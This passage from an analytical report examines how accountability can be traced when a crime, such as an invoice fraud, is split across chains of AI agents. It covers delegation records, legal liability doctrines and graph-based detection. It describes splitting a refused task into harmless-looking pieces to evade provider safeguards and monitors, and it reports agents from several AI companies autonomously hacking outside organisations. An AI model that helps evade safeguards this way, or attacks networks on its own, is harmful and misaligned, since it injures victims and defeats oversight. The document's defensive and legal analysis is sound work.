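- **Policy checkability:** the record contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule. If a person had to approve the page and the log has no field for approvals, the question has no answer, however much else the log contains.
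- **Responsibility attribution:** the investigator can follow the action back through the agents to whoever started the task.
- **Evidence integrity:** the investigator can tell whether somebody has altered the record. Protection ranges from none, through logs that allow only additions and logs linked by hashes, to signed records that an outsider can check.

A delegation record mainly helps with responsibility and integrity. It cannot replace a log of what each agent actually did.

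Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software is far from meeting these conditions. They cite a scan of six prominent open-source projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than missing audit records, so they support the argument only indirectly, because an investigator has less reason to trust a tool's log if an attacker could have taken control of the tool.

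Keeping better records seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-linked record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. But Aegis records only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of hand-offs behind them. The test therefore shows that signed logging is practical, but not that a company can trace a task to its source with little overhead.

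Some evidence can survive the loss of logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (the small units of text a model produces) to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its attribution score was 22 to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

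The method gives an investigator some evidence, but only if the agents' operator added the pattern beforehand. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, not the messages the agents exchanged, so it could not reveal a hand-off that left no trace in that text.

### Progress on standards

Signed records are useful between companies only if each company can read and trust the others' records. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised an agent's action after three or four hand-offs. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts, handles one hand-off well but was not built for long chains. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations could fully see how their agents communicated with one another.

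Three bodies were working on parts of the problem. One of them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had published a concept paper in February on agent identity and proof of who did what, but the paper gave no instructions for building a system. NIST had also launched a wider initiative on agent standards.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, proposed tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so that a service can tell when an agent is acting for someone. Under another of its standards, users receive requests for approval on their own devices. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could answer such requests as fast as agents would make them.

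The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had received a draft architecture for agent identity. Its security section still read "TODO Security".

Liu and Yu cite an unfinished IETF draft from May on auditing how agents delegate and interact. By November, Nguyen and Husain could build their system, ATI, on drafts from an IETF working group for identifying software and verifying its requests, and on a finished 2025 standard for reporting what a system is running. With these, a company can check which organisation an outside agent belongs to and whether it reports running its approved model and instructions. But ATI's log does not yet record who delegated a task to whom, which is the record most needed to trace accountability through a chain of agents.

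HDP's own draft is an individual submission to the IETF, and no working group had adopted it when Dalugoda wrote.

### A fresh chain for each piece

The main objection to delegation records is that a valid chain proves who authorised each step but not that the steps are innocent when combined. In the original invoice fraud, the principal used three separate agents, which would create three chains of one record each. Every signature would be valid and every scope modest, but nothing would connect the chains.

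An orchestrator on the principal's own computer could do this automatically, by taking the result of one task and starting a new chain for the next. A person can also do it by hand, as the BOSSAI operator did. Using a different identity for each chain may add little difficulty. The identity system in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) is designed on the assumption that attackers can register valid agent identities at negligible cost.

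Even an unbroken chain of signed records may contain a false purpose. The GTG-1002 hackers, who falsely claimed to work for security firms, could have put that claim in a signed record. The signature would have shown who made the claim, but not whether it was true.

Patil tries to detect harmful steps by comparing the description of each subtask with the purpose stated at the start of the chain. A standard language model caught 1.7% of the malicious descriptions. Training on 190 examples from government work raised this to 88.3%, but when attackers carefully paraphrased their requests, detection fell to 13% (3 of 23 cases). A subtask can also match the stated purpose and still be part of a crime if that purpose is a lie.

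Nguyen and Husain had the same difficulty with collusion. In one of their tests, a single request gathers a student's private data from two university offices to build a profile. Honest work across the two offices looks exactly the same, so a rule blocking the request would also block that work. ATI lets the request through and flags it for someone to review.

### Refusing requests without a record

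Supporters can reply that a delegation record is useful as long as it makes somebody answerable for each piece of work, even if it doesn't reveal that the work is part of a crime. Services could therefore refuse any request without a signed record, just as a bank is not allowed to send a transfer without the required details.

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulated group of universities where an outsider asks an agent for a student's grades. Without any protection, the agents stopped 20% of these attempts. When every request had to carry a valid signature, ATI stopped all of them. Across the 11 kinds of attack they measured at every stage, the full set of checks raised the share stopped from 40% to 80%. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The agents used fairly small, older models, but a signature check does not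 depend on how capable the model is.

Refusing unsigned requests would prevent a principal from sending the pieces anonymously, but not from starting a fresh signed chain for each one. If services also required the first record to name a verified person, as in know-your-agent schemes, the same name would appear at the start of all three chains unless the principal used other people's identities.

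A service could also accept a request with a weak record but treat it as riskier, for instance by limiting what the agent may do or asking a person to approve it. Financial rules offer a precedent in their treatment of "unhosted wallets", which people use to hold cryptocurrency without a company. Payments directly between such wallets fall outside the travel rule because no regulated firm is there to attach the details. FATF (2026) recommends that cryptocurrency firms make additional checks when dealing with higher-risk unhosted wallets. An AI service could likewise make additional checks on requests from agents that people run on their own machines.

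The difficulty is getting developers to adopt signatures. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests. A service that refused all unsigned requests now would turn away most of its honest users, but developers have little reason to add signatures until many services refuse requests without them.

The travel rule suggests that legislation alone would not solve this quickly. FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency in 2018. By 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed travel rule laws for cryptocurrency firms, but 55 of those had not yet issued findings or taken supervisory or enforcement action under them. As with payments, a principal could take the work to whichever service checked least.

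Even if every agent signed its hand-offs, there would be no signed record of the last step of the invoice fraud, because the principal sends the letters personally. Signing might still help the customers if the real supplier's agents always signed its invoices. An unsigned letter announcing a new payment page would then give customers a reason to call the supplier before paying.

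## The view that the law should hold a person liable whatever the agents knew

A court could convict the principal in the invoice fraud even without a signed record of who sent the letters. It may never fully establish who did what in a chain, but the law can settle in advance who is liable for the result. Employers, for example, generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers knew nothing about it. Supporters of legal liability argue that chains of AI agents need rules like this more urgently than they need complete records.

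This view is strongest when a principal has deliberately split a task. A prosecutor then has to prove what the principal did and intended, and bank records, messages or a witness may be enough. In the BOSSAI case, prosecutors worked back from an undertaker to the alleged hackers without first having to establish which of the 12 agents had copied which record. The law cannot identify the principal, but once somebody has, it can make most of the gaps in the chain unimportant.

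### Acting through someone who does not know

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who carries out part of a crime without the knowledge that would make them guilty. The law treats the person who set them to work as having done the act. The US federal version, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) (*Principals*, 2011), applies to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they or somebody else performed it directly. That person faces the same punishment as someone who committed the crime personally.

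The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule in *United States v. William Ruffin* (1979). Olga Defreitas ran a publicly funded programme in Brooklyn for young pregnant women. Her friend William Ruffin owned a condemned building through his company. He knew that nobody would finish renovating it, but he persuaded Defreitas to get her board's approval to keep renting it, and the programme paid $115,000 for a building it could not use. The fraud statute covered only people connected with a funded agency, which included Defreitas but not Ruffin. The jury nevertheless convicted him and acquitted her.

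Ruffin argued that he could not be guilty if Defreitas was innocent, but the court held that the intermediary's guilt or innocence was irrelevant under section 2(b). Defreitas was not obviously an innocent dupe, since Ruffin had paid about $30,000 to her or for her benefit, and her acquittal meant only that the prosecution had not proved her guilt. This uncertainty makes the case more useful for chains of agents, because the court could convict the person behind the scheme without settling what the intermediary knew.

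The Second Circuit also recounts an earlier case with a plainly unwitting intermediary. Private process servers, whose job was to deliver court papers, had not validly delivered them. A New York court clerk relied on their false paperwork and entered judgments against people who had never had proper notice. The clerk, like the agent that drafts a payment letter, did nothing unusual, and the process servers were guilty.

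Section 2(b) suits split tasks because liability under it depends on the pieces taken together. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), a guide for members of Congress, explains that the actions of the defendant and the intermediary must together amount to an offence, though neither's actions have to do so alone. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*, a model jury instruction, causing one indispensable element of the crime is enough. An explanatory note to the 1948 law mentions an innocent "agent or instrumentality", so a principal would probably gain little by arguing that an AI system is a tool and not an agent.

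The rule applies only if the defendant had the intent that the underlying crime requires and somebody completed the crime. If the police arrested the principal in the invoice fraud before any letters went out, prosecutors might need a different charge, such as attempted fraud.

Section 2 also does not punish people who help a crime unwittingly. According to the Congressional Research Service, an accomplice must know about the crime and want it to succeed. The companies that ran the agents in the invoice fraud would therefore not be charged as accomplices. Critics of the AI industry may suspect that some companies would prefer not to know, and the law has a doctrine for people who deliberately avoid finding out.

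### Choosing not to look

The leading US case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision reproduced by FindLaw. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its appearance. It chose a model sold abroad, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents, without mentioning that the design was a copy. The lawyer found no relevant patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company.

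SEB did have a US patent, and Pentalpha argued that it had not known. The Court ruled that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if the defendant met two conditions:

1. The defendant believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Recklessness (merely knowing of a serious risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed) are not enough. The Court also rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk", partly because that test required no active effort to stay ignorant. The evidence against Pentalpha met the Court's stricter test, and the Court considered its silence towards the lawyer especially strong evidence.

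Much like a subagent, the lawyer gave an honest answer to a question from which the client had removed the important part. A principal who removes the purpose from every request may likewise be creating evidence of guilt. The omission is weaker evidence with AI agents, because orchestrators routinely leave out the purpose for ordinary technical reasons.

Global-Tech was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the Court's test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The table applies the test to some choices a provider or deployer might make. The answers are predictions, since they depend on what could be proved in court about the company's beliefs.

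| The company's choice | Did it think a crime was likely? | Did it act to avoid finding out? | Wilfully blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never builds a monitor that compares accounts | It knows only that some customers commit fraud | No, it simply does not look | Probably not |
| It deletes a hospital's prompts under a privacy agreement | No | It deletes records, but to protect patients | Probably not |
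| It receives a convincing alert about two accounts and cancels the review so that nobody confirms it | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| After complaints from victims, it tells staff not to ask a customer about its payment pages | Yes, if it believed the complaints | Yes | Probably |

Switching off monitoring for a test, as OpenAI had done before its agents attacked Hugging Face, would meet the second condition only if the purpose was to avoid finding something out and staff believed beforehand that an attack was likely.

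Even a finding of wilful blindness may not be enough to hold a provider responsible for a customer's crime, because it establishes only knowledge, and an accomplice must also intend the crime to succeed. A provider that would rather its customers did not commit fraud lacks that intent, however little it does to stop them.

The test also gives companies a reason not to monitor their customers closely. A company that does will sometimes have strong reason to suspect a customer, and must then act or risk liability, while a company that never builds a monitor avoids that risk. Banks do not have this choice, because the law requires them to monitor.

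### Punishing the splitting itself

Legislators can avoid some arguments about knowledge by making the splitting itself an offence, as Congress did with cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* says that several appeals courts had not considered it a crime to split deposits to avoid a bank report. Prosecutors had tried section 2(b), on the theory that the customer had caused an innocent bank to break its reporting duty. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, some courts accepted this theory, and others objected that the duty to report belonged to the bank and not to the customer.

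Congress settled the matter in 1986 with 31 U.S.C. 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which bars anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping to structure one, for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender was breaking another law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

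Prosecutors soon charged a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, with the offence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno in October 1988 and returned to the casino a week later with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, but not a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. The government never claimed that the money came from crime.

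The Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The penalty at the time applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, so the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The majority thought people might split cash for reasons that were not wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Others might fear that burglars would learn of the money, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

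The decision disrupted prosecutions across the country because investigators had rarely collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law. The government had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked courts to reopen theirs. Congress changed the law within the year. For offences completed after 23 September 1994, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reports, so the Court's shopkeeper would now be guilty.

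### Whether a similar offence could cover split tasks

The structuring offence depends on a fixed, public threshold of $10,000, and anyone who is told about it can avoid the offence by depositing the money all at once. Dividing a task among AI agents has no such threshold. Anthropic recommends an orchestrator with subagents for most uses, so a ban on splitting alone would cover a large share of honest work.

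The nearest equivalent might be an offence of splitting a task to evade a provider's safeguards. Evidence of that purpose could sometimes be strong, for example if an agent refused the whole task and the same person then sent it in pieces from new accounts. But a refusal doesn't show that a task is unlawful. Refusals differ between companies, change with each new model, and are sometimes mistaken. A security consultant might split up a lawful job because a model had wrongly refused it. A business might divide a confidential project between two providers so that neither could see all of it, which is similar to the Court's example of the former spouse. Unless it made an exception for research, the offence would also cover Kothamasu and colleagues, who split 253 harmful tasks to study the problem.

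Lawmakers could instead limit the offence to people who act with the purpose of committing or hiding another crime. That would protect the consultant and the business, but prosecutors would have to prove the wider plan, which is already the difficult part. The offence would mainly help because it could apply before the crime was complete, when section 2(b) does not, and could increase the sentence, as the ten-year penalty does for structuring.

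Lawmakers could copy section 5324 more closely if the law first created a duty that a principal could evade. For example, a statute might require providers to verify anyone who asked for certain kinds of help with dangerous biology, and to keep a record. Splitting a request to stay outside that duty would then resemble splitting a deposit. This approach seems workable for a short list of dangerous subjects that a statute could describe precisely. It would not cover the invoice fraud, because none of its pieces belongs on such a list.

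### When no person intended the crime

The doctrine of innocent agency requires a guilty person, but an AI agent may do something harmful that nobody wanted. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes this problem after a series of admissions by AI companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and models belonging to Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked other outside organisations, in several cases during tests. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden. The systems had acted autonomously, and there was no evidence that anyone had designed them to attack other networks.

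Law enforcement seemed to agree. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, but should not punish someone whose lawful model a criminal later changed. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. This gap is widest for accidents. A principal who deliberately uses agents to break into a network has the necessary intent, and the agents' lack of it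 is no defence.

The Associated Press also quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares an AI developer to the owner of a tiger. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, because the danger was foreseeable. Nelson's comparison concerns carelessness, but under the traditional rule for wild animals, the owner must pay even if the lock was sound. The debate over who should compensate victims is largely about which of these rules to apply to AI.

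### Who pays when the principal cannot be found

Suppose a customer has paid $100,000 through the fraudulent page and the principal has vanished. Suppose also that a web-design firm deployed the agent that built the page, and that the agent ran on Provider Two's model. The customer could try to recover the money from the firm, Provider Two, or any other business that accepted part of the work.

The deployer is the easiest to hold liable, since it chose to offer the agent to the public. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (October 2026) that US consumer protection law holds companies liable for what their autonomous agents do. California's AB 316, in force since January, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 only removes that defence, so the customer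 would still have to show that the web-design firm did something for which the law makes it liable, and the agent had simply built the page that its client ordered.

The provider usually has more money, but US courts have become less willing to hold general-purpose services responsible for their users. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's March decision in favour of Cox, an internet provider. Over two years, Cox had received more than 163,000 notices identifying customers who were infringing copyright, and a jury had awarded a billion dollars against it. The Court reversed the verdict because Cox had neither encouraged the infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, and knowing about it was not enough to make Cox liable. McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* suggests that the reasoning may extend to other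 general-purpose services, such as online marketplaces. If courts applied it to AI, a provider might not be liable even if it had ignored thousands of warnings.

An AI provider differs from an internet company in that its model writes the words. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, contrasts carriers such as telephone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, with publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. In June, a German court treated Google as a publisher of its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. That reasoning applies better to the false letter in the invoice fraud than to the page, because a model wrote the letter. However, the principal decided to send the letter, whereas Google showed its summaries to the public directly.

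*Intelligent AI Delegation* would place responsibility on whoever accepted the work. In that paper, three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), propose that liability should follow the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, then A can hold B liable for C's failure, and B can recover the money from C. Nobody can escape by blaming a subcontractor. In a long chain, the person at the start can hardly inspect every agent at the end, so they add "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must do one of two things:

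1. It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down the chain.
2. It stops and asks the human principal for fresh authority.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. An agent could draft a payment page freely, but would face a firebreak before publishing it. They also warn against "moral crumple zones", in which a company gives a person nominal control of a process so that the person will take the blame.

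The proposal works well for a principal whose subcontractors fail them. In a split task, however, the principal is the wrongdoer, and the victim has no contract with anyone in the chain. The customer who lost $100,000 could not rely on the agreement between the web-design firm and its client. The second option is also weak against fraud, because the principal would willingly give new authority. A firebreak would protect outsiders only if the law let them claim against the company that accepted liability, or if the request for authority had to go to someone whose identity the company had verified.

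Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website in June 2026, explains why existing civil law struggles with such chains. Product liability rules for component makers assume that somebody chose the components in advance, but an orchestrator may select another company's agent during the task. The rule that makes employers liable for harm their employees cause requires a principal who authorised the work, and it may be unclear who that is when agents from three companies hire one another. Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed.

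Srinivasan recommends compulsory logs of every hand-off, a standard identity for each agent, and rules on how companies should share liability. The sharing rule can determine how much a victim recovers. Suppose the customer loses $100,000 and a court finds the principal 90% at fault and the web-design firm 10%. Under proportional fault, the customer can recover only $10,000 from the firm. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $100,000 from the firm, which must then try to find the principal. Srinivasan's third option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would help if a well-known company had built the orchestrator, but in the invoice fraud the principal coordinated the work personally.

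In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose such evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had been at fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that paid a false invoice could not use it.

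### Charging companies that could not have known

Two proposals in the US Congress differ on whether developers should be liable only when they are careless. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

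Split tasks are a good argument for the stricter rule. When every piece looks harmless, every company can truthfully say that it behaved reasonably, and the victim bears the whole loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot remove the danger. A provider earns money from each customer and can spread an occasional loss across all of them through its prices or insurance, while the customer who paid the false invoice has no such income and no way to spread the loss.

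Strict liability could also encourage precautions that a court would never think to demand. Let *H* be the average loss from a fraud, *n* the number of frauds a year that pass through a provider, and *d* the share that a new safeguard would prevent. A provider that pays for every loss saves money by adopting the safeguard if its yearly cost *c* satisfies

$$c < d\,n\,H.$$

If there were 50 frauds a year of $100,000 each, a monitor that prevented an extra 10% of them would be worth up to $500,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, the provider has this incentive to use the monitor only if a court would consider it a reasonable precaution.

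The same formula supports the objection. If no safeguard could have revealed the fraud, *d* is zero and the provider pays the same amount whatever it does. Liability then can't make the provider more careful, and can only raise the price of the service or lead the provider to turn away customers who look risky, most of whom are honest. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar complaint in 2024, when the agency penalised the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson thought punishing a developer because others might misuse a tool with many purposes would discourage innovation.

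Supporters can answer that a company's earlier decisions partly determine what it could have known. A provider decides how long to keep records, whether to compare accounts and how carefully to check identities. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught about ten percentage points more attacks than one without a memory, so for some split tasks *d* is above zero. But this reply does not fit the web-design firm, which had no letter and no supplier's name and could not have found them by monitoring its own records better.

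Such a company is more fairly compared to an insurer than to a wrongdoer, and UK payments regulation offers a precedent. In October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks normally split the cost equally, whether or not either could have spotted the fraud. The scheme works partly because it has a cap and because the two banks that must pay are easy to identify for every payment. A chain of AI agents has no such obvious pair, and a court would also have to decide which of the companies had caused the loss.

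Criminal punishment is much harder to defend on these grounds, because insurance can cover a company's bill but not a prison sentence. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger if the liability is civil, capped at an amount companies can insure, and limited to the company that performs the last step an outsider relies on, such as publishing a page that collects money. The web-design firm would then have a reason to verify its client before publishing. The rule would still not reach principals who run an open model on their own computers, since there may be no company to hold liable.

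## Whether a split task leaves a pattern that leads back to its organiser

A liability rule can compensate a victim even if no one finds the principal. Finding the principal depends partly on whether a split task leaves a recognisable pattern in the records. If it does, providers could search for that pattern, much as banks already search networks of payments for suspicious shapes. Investigators could follow it back to its source, much as security analysts trace damage on a computer back to its cause. If it does not, accountability has to rely more on identity checks and liability rules.

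### The shapes that launderers make

Analysts who search payments for laundering first turn them into a graph, a network of points joined by links. Each account is a point, and each payment is an arrow from the sender to the recipient. Launderers often produce one of these shapes:

- Fan-out: one account pays many others.
- Fan-in: many accounts pay one.
- Scatter-gather: one account pays several middle accounts, which all pay the same final account.
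- Gather-scatter: many accounts pay into one, which then pays many others.
- Cycle: money passes through several accounts and returns to its starting point, as in the loops that Bonato and colleagues found at Rabobank.

A launderer who uses money mules tends to produce a scatter-gather because he wants the money back. But honest payments form these patterns too, as when a payroll makes a fan-out or rent paid to a landlord makes a fan-in. Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025) searched real Chinese payment data for scatter-gathers in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, and one of the groups they found was a school collecting money.

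Analysts therefore measure how closely a group of accounts fits the shape. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, give each account a score based on all accounts up to two payments away. When there is only one account at the far end, the score is

$$\text{score} = d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{mid}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{far}}$ is the share of middle accounts that deal with the far account, and $d_{\text{mid}}$ is the share of possible links among the middle accounts that exist. If an account pays three people who all pay the same far account but have no dealings with one another, the score is 1, the highest possible. If two of them also pay each other, one of the three possible links exists and the score falls to 0.67. Friends and colleagues are presumably more likely to pay one another than mules are.

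### Following marked money

A scatter-gather does not prove that the same money went all the way through. Tian and colleagues describe a simple method for estimating how much of it did. The analyst picks an account, treats everything it pays out as marked, and follows the marked money from account to account using two rules:

1. Money mixes inside an account. If an account receives $M_{\text{in}}$, of which $m_{\text{in}}$ is marked, and pays out a smaller total $M_{\text{out}}$, then the marked part of what it pays out is $m_{\text{in}} \times M_{\text{out}} / M_{\text{in}}$.
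2. The marked income of an account is the sum of the marked money it receives from all senders.

The analyst then works out what share of each account's income is marked. A share above a chosen threshold suggests a connection to the starting account.

Suppose a source pays $9,000 to each of three middle accounts. Each account also has other income and sends one payment to a collector.

| Middle account | Marked money in | Other money in | Paid to collector | Marked part of payment |
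|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $7,200 |
| B | $9,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| C | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 |

The collector receives $25,000 from the three accounts, $17,700 of it marked, and another $4,500 from elsewhere. Its marked share is $17,700 out of $29,500, or 60%. At the 40% threshold Tian and colleagues use in their own example, the method flags the collector and all three middle accounts.

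Suppose the collector pays $2,000 in rent to a landlord who receives $10,000 from other tenants. The marked part of the rent is $1,200, only 10% of the landlord's income, so the method does not flag the landlord. It can therefore distinguish the account where the money gathers from an account that received only a little of it.

An analyst can start from any account, so the marks do not show that the money is criminal. If a mother sent money to three children who share a flat, and they all paid the same landlord, she would look much like the source.

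### How well the methods find rare cases

Laundering is rare, so a useful detection method needs high precision (most flagged accounts are really involved) as well as high recall (most involved accounts are flagged). *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) describes a staged search meant to improve both. The search first discards accounts that look normal, then builds a group of closely connected accounts around each remaining one and flags the groups that are statistically unusual. The paper's version of recall gives more weight to accounts that handled more of the money.

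All the results in the table come from synthetic data, which researchers generate with a simulator so that they know which accounts are guilty.

| Method | How common laundering was | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked money (Tian and colleagues) | 10% of accounts | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Marked money (Tian and colleagues) | 0.07% of accounts | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Marked money (Tian and colleagues) | 0.014% of accounts | 0.03 | 0.18 |
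| Shape score with a decision tree (Deprez and colleagues) | 0.036% of accounts, scatter-gather only | 0.54 | About 0.23 |
| Shape score with a decision tree (Deprez and colleagues) | 0.015% of accounts, scatter-gather only | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Search in stages (Tariq and colleagues) | Higher-crime version | About 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Search in stages (Tariq and colleagues) | Lower-crime version | Not given | 0.03–0.35 |

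The marked-money method works well when one account in ten is involved in laundering, but poorly when such accounts are rare. In the hardest test, roughly 100 of about 706,000 accounts were involved in laundering. The method found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged around 550 others. Its accuracy was still 99.9%, because almost all the accounts were legitimate.

Deprez and colleagues' score had a precision of only about 0.001 on the smaller dataset when used by itself. The 0.54 in the table comes from a decision tree that they trained on labelled examples, using the scores of each account and its neighbours. They warn that results at a single threshold can mislead. A lower threshold would catch more launderers but also produce more false alarms.

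Many laundering transactions may also have no recognisable shape. In the larger dataset that Deprez and colleagues used, about four in five belonged to none of the simulator's eight named patterns. That proportion reflects the simulator's design, so it is not an estimate for real crime.

The evidence from real payments is incomplete but somewhat more encouraging. Tian and colleagues tested a two-institution version of their search on one day of payments involving Alipay and a Chinese online bank. They checked 100 of the groups it found. In 59, more than half of the accounts had a record of illegal activity, and another 39 contained at least one such account. This suggests good precision, but the check could not show how many laundering groups the search missed.

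Tariq and colleagues, by contrast, report recall but not precision. Among 385,100 accounts at a real bank, their list of the 3,851 most unusual included about 80% of the known alerts. The data contained only 600 known cases, so at most 16% of the listed accounts could have been known cases.

Deprez and colleagues trained a neural network to find scatter-gather schemes in the larger dataset, first using only the pattern of links. None of the 1,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious was involved in one. When they added facts about the payments, such as their number, amounts and currencies, 19% of the top 1,000 were involved. The pattern of links was of little use by itself, and messages between AI agents have no amounts or currencies to add to it.

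### Tracing damage back through a computer

Security analysts often start with a known harm and work backwards. Suppose an employee finds a damaged file on an office computer. The operating system can log each time a program starts another program, opens a file or connects to the internet. Analysts turn this log into a provenance graph, which links each recorded event to the events that led to it. They might find that a script damaged the file, that a word processor started the script, and that the word processor had just opened the email attachment through which the attack came in.

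The main difficulty is "dependency explosion", in which the number of possible causes multiplies with each step back through the log. The log shows which files a program opened but not which of them affected its output, and some programs interact with thousands of files. If the script came from a program that had read 200 files, all 200 are possible causes. If each of those files came from another program that had read 200 files, there are 40,000 possible causes only two steps back. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sets out to reduce this problem, reports that less than 0.001% of the events in such logs belong to an attack.

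Older tools reduce the graph by looking for rare events or estimating how strongly one event influenced another. MINOS uses language models instead. It uses one model to generate a description of what the attacker probably did just before the events already found, and another to search the log for it. If the search would return more than 50 events, the system narrows it. For each event that remains, MINOS uses one model to generate the case that the event was malicious, another to generate the case that it was benign, and a third to classify it.

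Wang and colleagues compared MINOS with two older tools on 14 attacks from public research datasets. The attacks consisted of 24 events on average.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Average events in reconstructed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
| DepImpact | 0.66 | 0.24 | 68 |
| MINOS | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |

MINOS achieved a precision of 0.64 even though attack events were extremely rare. It had an advantage over the laundering searches because the researchers always started it from an event they knew was malicious. A confirmed starting point rules out everything unconnected to it. Graphs are therefore likely to be more useful for tracing a known harm than for discovering an unknown one.

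MINOS also relied on information about how attacks usually unfold. When the researchers removed its list of the attack stages found so far, its precision fell to 0.28. The invoice fraud described earlier would give such a system fewer recognisable stages to track, since its pieces are all ordinary office work.

AI agents are especially prone to dependency explosion. An agent may read dozens of documents and messages before it writes a sentence, and anything in its context window could have influenced that sentence.

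### Provenance graphs for agents

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-BOM, a provenance graph for agents. Some of its nodes represent lasting components, such as agents, models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others represent what happens during a job, such as outside inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. The table shows some of the links for the version of the invoice fraud in which an orchestrator hands out the work.

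| Link type | What it joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
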